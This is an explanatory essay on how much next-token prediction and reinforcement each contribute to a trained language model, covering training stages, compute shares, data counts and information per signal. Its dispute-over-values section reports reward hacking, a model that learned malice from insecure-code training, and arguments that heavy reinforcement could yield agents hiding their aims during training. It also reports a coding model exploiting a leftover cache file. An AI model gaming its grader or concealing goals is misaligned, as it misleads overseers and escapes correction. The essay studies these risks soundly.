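# Measuring how much prediction and reinforcement each contribute to a trained system

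## What is being compared, and why the answer matters

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn in two ways. In predictive learning, the model guesses the next piece of a text, and training changes the model based on the difference between its guess and the real next piece. In reinforcement, training changes the model based on a score of its own behaviour, making that behaviour more or less likely in future. People learn in both ways too. AI safety researchers disagree about how much of a finished model each kind of learning accounts for, partly because they disagree about the facts and partly because "how much" can mean several things.

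### Next-token prediction

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After the fragment "Water freezes at zero degrees", a half-trained model might give "Celsius" a probability of 0.60 and "Fahrenheit" 0.10, and spread the other 0.30 over the rest of the vocabulary. Training lowers a number called the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is −ln(0.60), or about 0.51, if the document continues with "Celsius", and −ln(0.10), or about 2.30, if it continues with "Fahrenheit". It would be zero if the model had given the actual next token a probability of 1.

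The training program then works backwards through the network and shifts each parameter (the adjustable numbers inside the model, which run to billions or trillions) slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. At the output, the raw score for "Celsius" goes up in proportion to the missing 0.40, and the raw score for every other token goes down in proportion to the probability that the model wrongly gave it. Each token of text therefore corrects the scores for the whole vocabulary, and a document of a thousand tokens gives roughly a thousand such corrections. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), a paper on mixing the two kinds of learning, defines the objective as maximizing the sum, over the text, of the log-probability of each token given all the tokens before it.

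Truth and decency do not enter into this objective. If the author wrote "Fahrenheit", the update favours "Fahrenheit".

### Policy gradients

In reinforcement, the model learns from scores instead of from text it has to match. It generates a complete attempt at a task, called a rollout or an episode, and a person, a program or another model scores it. Policy-gradient methods then raise the probability of rollouts that score above average and lower the probability of the rest. The "policy" is whatever chooses the actions, which here is the language model.

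Suppose the task is to work out 17 × 6, and the model writes four rollouts with a few lines of working in each. One ends in 102 and scores 1, and the other three end in wrong numbers and score 0. Subtracting the average score of 0.25 gives the successful rollout a weight of 0.75 and each failure a weight of −0.25. The update raises the probability of every token in the successful rollout and lowers the probability of every token in the failures, in proportion to these weights. Subtracting the group's mean is the core of GRPO, a popular algorithm of this kind. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) notes that GRPO doesn't require training a second network to estimate the expected score. If all four rollouts succeed, or all four fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

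All the tokens in a rollout share one weight. In a successful rollout, a clever step and a pointless remark both become more likely, and working that reached 102 through two errors that happened to cancel gets the same 0.75 as sound working. Over many rollouts much of this averages out, because pointless remarks also appear in the failures. But a trick that reliably earns the score without doing the task becomes more common, which researchers call reward hacking.

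Prediction and reinforcement updates both change the log-probability of particular tokens, which makes them more alike than their descriptions suggest. In prediction, somebody else wrote the tokens and the weight on the update is always one, whereas in reinforcement the model wrote them and the weight depends on the score and can be negative. Because the updates are so similar in form, some training methods combine features of both.

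### The usual order of training

Pretraining comes first and is plain next-token prediction on a very large body of text, usually 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more according to Lambert (2026) in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*. It produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. In Lambert's example, a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had to continue a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3, a post-trained model of the same size, gave only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

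Post-training covers everything after pretraining. It normally starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect good answers to a range of requests and train the model to predict them token by token, with the same loss as in pretraining. Post-training therefore usually includes prediction as well as reinforcement.

Reinforcement from human preferences usually follows. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a separate network that scores answers. If answer A scores a and answer B scores b, the assumed probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)), which is about 88% when A leads by two points. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a policy-gradient method adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty term keeps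 the model from drifting too far from its fine-tuned starting point.

Developers often don't need the reward model for mathematics and code, because a program can check the final answer or run the tests. Lambert traces the name for this method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, to Tülu 3 in 2024, and its popularity to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. Since then, developers have tended to use more computing power at every stage, with a growing share going to checkable tasks. The sequence of stages is also a simplification. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that companies rarely run the preference pipeline once from start to finish, and instead keep revising the comparisons, the reward models and the test prompts.

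Brains learn from prediction and reinforcement at the same time. Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher who compares AI training with human development, said in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP that the brain predicts its incoming sensory signals while its reward circuitry supervises it throughout life.

### The dispute over values

A capability is what a system can do when it tries, and a value is a stable disposition to choose some outcomes over others it is equally able to bring about. A model that can either repair a faulty program or delete the test that exposes the fault has both capabilities, and its tendency to choose one over the other is a value.

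Pope hopes that AI systems can acquire human-like values in roughly the way humans do. In the interview he described both brains and language models as getting most of their cognition from prediction, with "a little bit of RL [reinforcement learning] on top" to point it in useful directions. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) make this idea more specific in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model learns in pretraining to simulate a huge cast of characters, because predicting what people write requires modelling the people. Post-training then selects one character, the helpful assistant, and refines it. They cite experiments in which a model trained to write insecure code also began to express a wish to harm people. A person who secretly plants security flaws is more likely to be malicious in general, so training on the flaws makes malicious characters more probable. If this is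 right, even the faults of such a system will be recognisably human.

Learning to predict human text can shape a model's dispositions for better or worse, depending on the text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of writing about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. They found that discussion of AI in the training text contributes to misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what the developers intended.

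Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works mainly on brain-like AI, gives reasons to fear artificial superintelligence (ASI) in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). He sees only two practical ways for an AI to find the actions it needs to do impressive things. It can imitate skilled humans, who are mostly not ruthless, or it can search for whatever actions bring about a desired result, which is what reinforcement trains it to do. Nothing built into such a search keeps the system to the spirit of a goal. If developers penalise lying, the system may learn only that getting caught is bad. Byrnes thinks today's language models get nearly all their abilities from imitation, so he accepts much of the optimists' picture of the present. He expects the decency that came with imitation to diminish as developers add reinforcement, and he doubts that imitation alone can ever reach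 superintelligence.

A commenter on Byrnes's later post, *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), argued that even a small share of reinforcement could set a model's goals. The commenter granted that pretraining supplies almost all the information in a model, but observed that much of it consists of facts such as which pastry a certain bakery is known for. Goals and habits of reasoning might take very little information to specify and still determine whether the system is dangerous. Byrnes largely agreed, but added that pretraining teaches goal-like patterns too. A base model will continue "I'm cold" with a remark about putting on a coat, and once the model can use tools, the same expectation can become an action. The comment seems to me stronger than Byrnes's reply, because it requires only that goals might be compact, which is hard to rule out.

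In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, argues that the effect of reinforcement depends on how much is applied. He thinks a modest amount only draws out a character that the base model already contained. Enough reinforcement on long tasks in the world, such as running a company, would in his view produce a coherent agent with its own aims, which has reason to gather resources and to hide those aims during training. At the start of 2024 he gave this route a 20 to 25% chance of being catastrophic, against 5 to 10% for pretraining alone, and he has since cut the pretraining figure to between 1 and 5%. In November 2025 he judged that developers had not yet done much training of this kind. Lambert lists training on agentic, multi-step tasks as the new phase of 2026, so the amount has probably grown. Marks and his co-authors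 likewise expect one of their main reasons for optimism, that post-training adds little that is new, to weaken as post-training grows.

Reinforcement need not push a model towards bad values. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* blames the misbehaviour of current models mainly on poor incentives in reinforcement, especially on tasks that are hard to grade. But OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues) tests whether rewarding good conduct in realistic situations can also improve conduct beyond the training tasks.

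The answer affects where safety work should go. If values come mostly from prediction, developers should focus on the content of pretraining text, and Marks and his co-authors recommend adding stories of admirable AIs. If values come mostly from reinforcement, the graders matter more. Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, told Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models. He also said that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

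### Five meanings of "contribution"

In 2016 the computer scientist Yann LeCun compared machine learning to a cake, with prediction as the cake itself, supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement as the cherry. Lambert's lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models* applies the image to language models and adds that, with agents, reinforcement may have outgrown the cherry in compute. The image leaves open what the size of a layer stands for. It could be any of five things, each with its own measure:

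- Compute share measures what a stage cost, as a fraction of all training operations or of chip time.
- Data volume measures what the learner met during the stage, in tokens of text or in scored rollouts.
- Information content measures how much the learner could have learned, in bits, given what it already expected.
- The weight update measures how much the stage changed the learner, by comparing the parameters before and after; its rank counts the independent directions of the change.
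- Behavioural attribution measures what would have been different without the stage, by comparing systems that went through it with systems that skipped it or went through another version.

Different measures of a training method's contribution can differ by orders of magnitude. Which side of the road to drive on is a single bit of information, but getting it wrong makes a driver behave very differently. For language models, Byrnes guesses that reinforcement on checkable tasks takes about 20% of training compute and allows that it could be over half, while the forum post *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* puts reinforcement's compute level with pretraining's or above it. Yet Byrnes estimates that even at half of the compute, reinforcement might supply only 0.01% of the information. He inferred that it would also make up about 0.01% of the change to the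 weights, unless the learning rates differed drastically. One reader objected that this did not follow, then mostly withdrew the objection after noticing that Byrnes had compared one token of pretraining with one whole rollout, while the reader had compared one token with one token.

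## Sorting the training stages and counting compute and data

Any figure for reinforcement's share of training depends on which steps count as reinforcement. Pretraining on web pages is clearly prediction and training with a policy gradient on mathematics problems is clearly reinforcement, but much of current post-training mixes the two. Reclassifying one large stage can change the figure more than errors in the arithmetic would.

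### Three sorting rules

The loss rule, as it can be called, classifies an update by the formula that training minimises. An update is prediction if it raises the log-probability of a given set of tokens, and reinforcement if a score multiplies that log-probability. Under the author rule, an update is prediction if somebody else wrote the tokens and reinforcement if the learner wrote them. Under the score rule, an update is reinforcement if a score of a model's behaviour determined which tokens to train on, or how strongly.

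All three rules class supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers as prediction. They start to disagree when models write the training data.

In the earlier example, where one of four attempts at 17 × 6 was correct, a developer could discard the three failures and fine-tune the model on the success. This is better labeled reinforcement, even though the loss is next-token prediction, because the model generated the tokens and the developer used a score to select them. A policy gradient that didn't subtract the average score would give the success a weight of 1 and each failure a weight of 0, which would change the model in the same direction. Subtracting the average reduces the noise in the gradient without changing its expected direction, as long as the model being updated also generated the rollouts.

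The loss rule does even worse on an experiment by Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*. They ran ordinary reinforcement on a 1.7-billion-parameter model for a thousand steps and saved every rollout. They then trained a fresh copy of the starting model to predict the saved rollouts, both right and wrong answers, with no scores. With one update per batch, in the original order, the copy followed the reinforced model's whole learning curve, with an average gap of between 0.2 and 1.1 percentage points on four tests of mathematics, science and logic. Repeating the original reinforcement updates on the same rollouts, with the scores, worked far worse, and accuracy on one mathematics test fell to nearly zero by step 100.

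The loss rule counts every update to the copy as prediction. But the scores had already influenced the data, because they had changed the model that wrote each later batch. When the researchers fed in the batches in reverse order, the copy's result on that mathematics test rose from about 57% to 70% within 100 updates, then fell back to about 57% as the copy reached the earliest rollouts. Applying the score rule properly requires checking how the data was produced as well as what happened to it during the current stage.

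### Methods that fall in between

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward model. For each answer, the program takes the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the model now gives it and the probability a frozen copy of the starting model gives it. The loss falls as the preferred answer's log ratio rises relative to the rejected one's. At the start both log ratios are zero, and the update pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the rejected one's down with equal weight, but this push weakens as the gap between the log ratios grows.

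A learner can be trained with positive weights on good answers and negative weights on bad ones, as in a policy gradient, without having written either answer. *Thomson* (2026), a report on adapting existing models to material such as case law and regulatory filings, describes such a case. Several open-weight models answered each request, and a judge model compared the answers in pairs and ranked them by wins. The developers added a next-token loss on the preferred answer to the DPO loss, so a single formula contained a predictive term and a scored term. They did this partly because the DPO loss can improve while both answers become less likely, provided that the rejected one's probability falls faster. They gave the next-token loss a large weight where facts or format had to be exact, and little or none for matters such as style and refusals.

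In distillation, a model learns from the outputs of another model, the teacher. The Chinese company DeepSeek has used two versions of it, one of them for V3.2. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how the company used large-scale reinforcement to train a separate specialist model for each of several domains, including mathematics and programming. The specialists then wrote training examples for the final model. Learning from these examples brought the final model almost to the specialists' level, and further reinforcement closed the gap.

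*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company replaced V4's last stage of reinforcement with on-policy distillation from more than ten specialist models. The student model writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities at every token towards those of the relevant specialist, without scoring the answer as a whole. Whether this stage counts as prediction or reinforcement under the loss rule depends on how a programmer implements it, because earlier work ran much the same method in reinforcement software, using the log ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's as each token's score. The question matters for many recent models. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) names merging many specialists in this way as the recipe of 2026.

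Models trained with reinforcement also write some of the text used in pretraining. *It's All Training* (2026) describes models that learned entirely from synthetic text. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been through reinforcement, wrote examples for training the project's helper models. Generating text took 10,804 of the project's 16,044 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for an hour), against 4,936 for training. In *Thomson*, about a third of the 200 billion tokens of continued pretraining were source documents that a model had rewritten. Ordinary web text contains some machine writing too. DeepSeek filtered mass-generated and templated pages out of V4's web data, but some machine writing surely gets through any such filter.

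Reinforcement can also start before pretraining has finished, so the names of the stages are a poor guide to the type of training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement to copies saved along the way. For the copy saved after only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from about 2% to about 18%, though some repeat runs at such early points failed to improve. The researchers also computed one update from scored rollouts and another from worked solutions, starting from the same parameters, and applied the average of the two. This step combines reinforcement and prediction, but a careful count can record each update separately.

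Composer 2.5, a coding model, has a prediction-style loss inside its reinforcement run. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that a rollout can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so one call to a tool that doesn't exist barely affects the final score. The company therefore inserts a hint where the mistake happened, such as a list of the available tools, and has the same model compute its probabilities with the hint included. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards those with it, for that turn only, while the usual score still applies to the whole rollout. This extra correction doesn't come from a score, but a person or program still had to judge that the turn went wrong.

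| Method | Loss | Who wrote the tokens | Where a score came in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on successful rollouts | Prediction | The learner | It selected the rollouts |
| DPO as in *Thomson* | Preference plus prediction | Other models | It ranked the answers |
| Learning from specialists' examples (*DeepSeek-V3.2*) | Prediction | Reinforced specialists | It trained the specialists |
| On-policy distillation (*DeepSeek-V4*) | Matching probabilities | The learner | It trained the specialists |
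| Pretraining on model-written text | Prediction | Other models | It trained some of the writers |
| Averaged updates (Bansal and colleagues) | Half of each | The learner and outside authors | It weighted the rollouts |
| Hints (Cursor) | Matching probabilities | The learner | A judgement picked the turn |

The definitions of the two kinds of learning suggest sorting training into three columns. Reinforcement should cover every update where a score of the learner's own output determined what it trained on or the direction of the update, including fine-tuning on successful rollouts. Prediction should cover updates on text that nobody deliberately shaped using scores of a model's behaviour. The remaining methods should go in a "mixed" column, with a note of where scores were used. With only the first two columns, someone applying the loss rule could classify V4's final stage as prediction,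 although DeepSeek ran it to pass on what the specialists had gained from fine-tuning and reinforcement.

### Operations and chip time

When a model processes or generates a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. In training, the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters, takes about 4 more per parameter, so training on a token takes about 6. A reinforcement learning token takes about 8, because the model has to generate the token before training on it.

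Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and only these active parameters go into the calculation. The larger version of DeepSeek-V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 4.9 × 10¹⁰ and 3.3 × 10¹³ gives about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. The rule leaves out the computation needed to relate each token to all the earlier ones, which becomes important for very long texts.

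Suppose a model has 10¹⁰ active parameters. Its developer pretrains it on 10¹³ tokens and then runs reinforcement on 10⁷ rollouts of 10⁴ tokens each, or 10¹¹ tokens in all.

- Pretraining takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²³ operations.
- Reinforcement takes 8 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹¹ = 8 × 10²¹ operations.
- Reinforcement's share is 8 × 10²¹ divided by 6.08 × 10²³, or about 1.3%.

A developer pays for chips by the hour, however, and chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other chips. Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical maximum speed that goes into useful operations. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assume utilisation of 15 to 35% for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning and 5 to 20% for reinforcement. The estimates here use 30% for pretraining, 15% for reinforcement,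 and the peak speed they use for Nvidia's H800 chip, 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Pretraining then needs about 562,000 GPU-hours and reinforcement about 15,000, or 2.6% of the total. At $2 per GPU-hour, pretraining costs about $1.1 million and reinforcement about $30,000.

For the same number of operations in each stage, reinforcement's share of chip time depends heavily on the utilisation assumed. The appendix to the same analysis gives a utilisation of 1 to 10% for reinforcement, which disagrees with the range in the main text. With typical values from the appendix, about 23% for pretraining and 3% for reinforcement, reinforcement's share in the example rises to about 9%. It reaches 32% with 35% utilisation for pretraining and 1% for reinforcement, and falls to 1% with 15% for pretraining and 20% for reinforcement.

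Generation causes most of the inefficiency, because a model must write its tokens one after another but can process a whole text at once in training. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which describes two models that reason in Cantonese, reports that generation took 81% of the time of a typical step for the smaller model and 87% for the larger, although it is only 2 of the 8 operations per parameter. The larger model's rollouts averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few ran to the limit of 16,384 and took up most of the clock time.

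The factor of 8 also leaves out grading. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) divides reinforcement's operations into writing rollouts, updating the model and computing rewards. In the best runs with a simple program as the grader, updates made up about 72% of the operations, close to the basic rule's 6 in 8, or 75%. With a 7-billion-parameter grader for a 3-billion-parameter model, updates fell to about 44%. In the worked example, a grader as large as the model itself would read every token, adding 2 operations per parameter each time and raising reinforcement's share from 1.3% to 1.6%.

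Rollouts at large companies can be far longer than those in the example. Lambert shows figures from one day of a production run at Microsoft, when the median software-engineering rollout took 93 minutes and 249 turns. Lambert also cites OpenAI's estimate that monitoring models' reasoning adds about 20% to the compute used by the activity being monitored. A count of training tokens would not include the time spent waiting or the compute used for monitoring.

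### Disclosed shares

DeepSeek's post-training budget for V3.2 was more than 10% of the pretraining cost, or more than 9% of the two combined. That budget includes fine-tuning, so reinforcement accounts for only part of it.

Cursor reports a much larger number, saying that 85% of Composer 2.5's compute goes into "additional training and RL". Cursor built the model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, so the other 15% is presumably Moonshot's training. If so, Cursor used between five and six times as much compute as Moonshot. But "additional training" includes a good deal of prediction. For the previous model, Composer 2, which has the same base, the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a long phase of continued pretraining on mostly code, a shorter phase on longer texts and a short round of supervised fine-tuning, all before reinforcement began. Cursor also used continued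 pretraining for Composer 2.5. Reinforcement's share could therefore be well below 85%, but we can't tell from the published number how far below.

Reinforcement's share of compute differs widely between two smaller projects that itemise their GPU-hours. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 35,000 GPU-hours of continued pretraining, 17,205 of supervised fine-tuning and 763 of reinforcement, which is 1.4% of the total. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, the main reinforcement stage took 1,697 GPU-hours, while continued pretraining, fine-tuning and preference optimisation together took 327, so the reinforcement stage made up 84% of the sum. Both projects started from existing models and did not count the original pretraining. Including it would make reinforcement's share smaller in both.

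The most recent figures for the leading companies are estimates. Lambert's November 2026 talk includes one by the research firm SemiAnalysis for the combined compute of Anthropic and OpenAI. In that estimate, pretraining's share fell from 67% in early 2024 to 7% at the end of 2026, while the share for post-training and reinforcement rose from 5% to 55%. Some of this shift is to be expected as budgets grow, since *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best split moves towards reinforcement as the total increases.

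The 55% is a share of everything the two companies do with their chips, including experiments and serving customers, not of the compute used to train any particular model. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models made up about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. For the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, they found 12% and 23% over slightly later periods. If those proportions still hold, most of the compute for post-training goes into trials, generated data and discarded runs. The SemiAnalysis estimate and DeepSeek's 10% are compatible because they are fractions of different totals.

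### Five ways to count data

Developers can count data as unique text, generated tokens, rollouts, distinct tasks or human judgements, and the choice can change which of two stages is larger. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on a pair of coding models, describes mid-training (a stage of prediction between pretraining and fine-tuning) on about 60 billion tokens and supervised fine-tuning with three passes over about 40 billion tokens. Mid-training uses more unique text, but fine-tuning processes twice as many tokens, about 120 billion. Compute scales with the number of tokens processed, while how much a model can learn depends more on the unique text.

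In the worked example, reinforcement has 10¹¹ generated tokens, 1% as many as the 10¹³ tokens of pretraining text. Even 1% overstates how much new material the model saw, because the words in a rollout are drawn from the model's own probabilities, while a web page contains facts the model didn't have, such as the date of a battle. If the model gives "heads" a probability of 0.6 and writes a thousand answers, about 600 of them will be "heads", and training it to predict those answers will on average leave the probability at 0.6. Sheng and colleagues note that the expected update from the first batch in their archive was zero, because the copy and the model that wrote the batch were still identical.

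The new information in reinforcement comes from outside the model. It consists of the score, whose capacity in bits is calculated separately, and the environment's replies, such as an error message, a test result or a web page that the model opened during the task. But a policy gradient usually trains the model only on the tokens it generated. In Composer 2, for instance, Cursor applies the final score to those tokens. The model can still learn what to do after a certain error message without being trained to predict the message.

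Rollouts are easy to multiply because a model can attempt the same task many times. Sheng and colleagues' main run had a thousand batches of 4,096 rollouts, or about 4.1 million in total. It used a collection of about 53,000 problems, so the model made about 77 attempts per problem on average. Cursor never trained Composer 2 on the same prompt twice, but the model still made a group of attempts at each prompt. If the developer in the worked example makes 16 attempts at each task, the 10⁷ rollouts cover 625,000 tasks.

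The number of distinct tasks is therefore a better measure of the variety of situations in which the model's behaviour was scored. DeepSeek generated over 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for V3.2. Composer 2.5 had 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. For some of them, a model deletes a feature from a working program. Composer 2.5 then has to restore the feature, and the program's existing tests grade the result. Such tasks draw on real code, but they also contain unintended shortcuts. In one case, Composer 2.5 found a leftover cache file and worked out the deleted function's signature from it. Thousands of tasks made the same way may share the same loophole, so counting them as independent would overstate their variety.

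Counting tasks has its own weakness, because it ignores how many good answers the model sees for each task. The mathematics collection that Bansal and colleagues used has an average of 23 worked solutions per problem. On the easier problems, when the model had 8 or 32 attempts, fine-tuning on one solution per problem gave about the same success rate as reinforcement. Fine-tuning on all the solutions, with the same number of problems, gave a higher success rate than reinforcement.

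Human judgements are the scarcest kind of data and perhaps the most relevant to values, since people use them to say which behaviour they want. Their number can fall even as reinforcement grows. For tasks that a program can't check, DeepSeek-V4's developers stopped using reward models trained on large sets of human comparisons. Instead, they wrote criteria for the tasks and had the model grade attempts against them, with only a small set of human annotations. One written criterion can then affect the scores of a million rollouts, and neither the number of human judgements nor the number of rollouts measures how much that criterion changed the model.

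### What the counts are good for

Compute counts suit questions about money, chips and time. Developers need them to decide how many chips to rent, and forecasters can use them to estimate when a company will be able to afford a larger run. They also help show who can take part. Lambert argues that complete post-training at the frontier is becoming too expensive for most researchers, as happened with pretraining around 2023. Data counts help answer similar questions, such as when a developer will run out of fresh text or of tasks that are still hard enough.

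The amount of compute a training stage uses fails as a measure of its influence in some simple cases. *CantoneseLLM v2* reports 1,697 GPU-hours for reinforcement, or 2,472 including failed attempts, and the extra 775 hours had no effect on the resulting models. Successful runs can also waste rollouts, because a problem that the model always solves or always fails takes up chip time but teaches it nothing. Composer 2.5 began to solve most of its problems during training, and Cursor had to keep selecting and creating harder ones.

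A model trained with less compute can be better than one trained with more. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes GPT-5's smaller training run to OpenAI's decision to concentrate on post-training, where extra compute brought a larger improvement at the time. If a unit of compute has more effect in one stage than in another, a stage's share of the compute can't also be its share of the influence.

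Sheng and colleagues give the clearest measurement of how much more compute reinforcement uses than a model needs to learn the resulting behaviour. They went back to the starting model and trained it repeatedly on only the last batch of rollouts, 0.1% of the total. On a set of logic puzzles, this cut the starting model's gap to the fully reinforced model from 71.9 percentage points to 0.9. They conclude that much of the compute in reinforcement goes into discovering better behaviour, and that learning the behaviour from examples takes far less. The method worked less well for a smaller model on school mathematics, where training on the last batch left a gap of 5.2 points, compared with 3.0 for the last five batches and 0.9 for the last fifty.

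The thousand steps of search were still necessary because they produced the last batch of examples to copy. So using a lot of compute for reinforcement doesn't prove that the model changed a lot, and training on a small set of examples can reproduce most of what that compute achieved. These results concern accuracy on problems with checkable answers, and a habit such as reward hacking might not transfer to the copy as easily as the ability to solve puzzles.

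## Estimating the information in each training signal

Training on ten thousand tokens of web text takes about as much compute as training on a rollout of the same length. But the text gives the model ten thousand right answers to learn from, while the rollout often gives it only one score. Information theory measures both signals in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

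### Right answers and pass/fail scores

If a learner gave an event probability p, the event carries −log₂ p bits when it happens. An event with probability 1/2 carries one bit, and an event with probability 1/1,024 carries ten. The loss in next-token prediction is the same quantity in different units, and dividing it by 0.693 converts it to bits. A model that gives "Celsius" a probability of 0.60 and "Fahrenheit" a probability of 0.10 gets 0.74 bits if "Celsius" comes next and 3.3 bits if "Fahrenheit" does.

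If a model passes a pass/fail test with probability p, a pass carries −log₂ p bits of information and a fail carries −log₂(1 − p) bits. Weighting each by its probability gives the average information per attempt, the binary entropy H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). With p = 0.01, a pass carries 6.6 bits but happens in only 1% of attempts, and a fail carries about 0.015 bits, so the average is about 0.08 bits per attempt.

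| Chance of the right answer | Example | Bits from seeing the right answer | Average bits from a pass/fail score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 equally likely answers | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 equally likely answers | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 100 equally likely answers | 6.6 | 0.08 |

Dwarkesh Patel makes this comparison in an essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. He notes that the pass/fail score carries more information than the right answer when p is above one half. At p = 0.9, the score carries 0.47 bits and the right answer only 0.15. But the first figure is an average over passes and failures, while the second covers only the case where the true answer is the one the model favored. If the model's 90% confidence is well calibrated, then one time in ten the true answer will be one it gave a probability of at most 10%, and seeing that answer carries at least 3.3 bits. Averaged over both cases, seeing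 the answer also carries at least 0.47 bits. It could hardly carry less than the score, because anyone who knows the answer can work out the score.

*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* compared the two signals in a small experiment of 60 training runs, in which a model had to memorise a random number between 1 and N. The theory predicts that a learner shown the number needs one episode regardless of N, while a learner told only "right" or "wrong" needs a number of episodes proportional to N. The results supported both predictions. When N is 1,024, the number contains ten bits, but random guessing takes about a thousand tries on average. If the replies were "too high" and "too low" instead, about ten guesses would be enough, because each could halve the remaining range. Both kinds of reply have two possible values, but "wrong" is nearly certain in advance,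 so it provides almost no information.

### Why reinforcement needs some early successes

An untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has about one chance in 100,000 of completing "The sky is" with "blue". Under prediction training, seeing the correct word provides 16.6 bits of information, and the update directly raises the probability of "blue". Under reinforcement, the model would have to guess words and learn whether each was right. Nearly all its guesses would be wrong, and the feedback would provide an average of 0.00018 bits per guess.

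Patel argues that this low-information stretch takes up most of the training. He takes scaling laws, the regular relationships between compute and performance, to suggest that each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes about the same amount of compute. Going from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 would then take as much compute as going from 1 in 10 to near certainty. There are five such steps between 1 in 100,000 and near certainty, and pass/fail scores carry a useful amount of information only over the last one or two.

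In GRPO, if a model passes one time in a hundred and makes 16 attempts at each problem, about 85% of the groups contain no success, so every weight in those groups is zero. If it passes one time in 100,000, only one group in about 6,000 contains a success. When a success comes, the update depends on a single rollout, including whatever was accidental in it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics, compares learning from checkable rewards to estimating the frequency of a rare event.

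One partial remedy is to maximise the logarithm of the pass rate instead of the pass rate. This divides each problem's gradient by its pass rate, so rare successes count for more. The survey *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) cites work in which this objective beat GRPO when many problems were very hard at first. The log objective still requires an occasional success.

Pretraining usually provides those successes. According to *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, reinforcement for reasoning became practical only with base models from about 2024 on. Patel thinks this also explains why reinforcement so often seems to draw out abilities that the base model already had, since a model without them would have had almost nothing to learn from. Developers can also keep the pass rate in the useful range by ordering tasks by difficulty, or by having a game-playing system compete against an opponent of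 nearly equal strength, so that it wins about half the time. As Composer 2.5 improved, Cursor searched for harder problems to keep the pass rate from rising too high.

### Ord's estimate of bits per token

The best-known estimate of the gap comes from Oxford researcher Toby Ord, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A model that predicts from token frequencies alone can still learn about 11 bits from each token. Ord puts the figure at about 3 bits once pretraining is well under way, because by then the model can predict much of the text from context.

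For reinforcement, Ord starts from the length of a rollout. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on a competition mathematics problem, and an updated version used about 23,000. One bit spread over more than 10,000 tokens is less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord considers a million output tokens a reasonable guess for tasks that take a skilled person an hour or two. If such a task ends in a pass or fail, the model gets less than a millionth of a bit per token.

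Dividing 3 by these two figures gives ratios of 30,000 and 3 million. Ord gives a range of a thousand to a million, and the lower end fits rollouts of a few hundred tokens. The ratio is roughly three times the rollout's length in tokens, so it grows whenever developers move to longer tasks, even if the scores are as good as before. Reinforcement also takes about 8 operations per parameter per token, compared with 6 for prediction, which widens the gap per unit of compute by a third.

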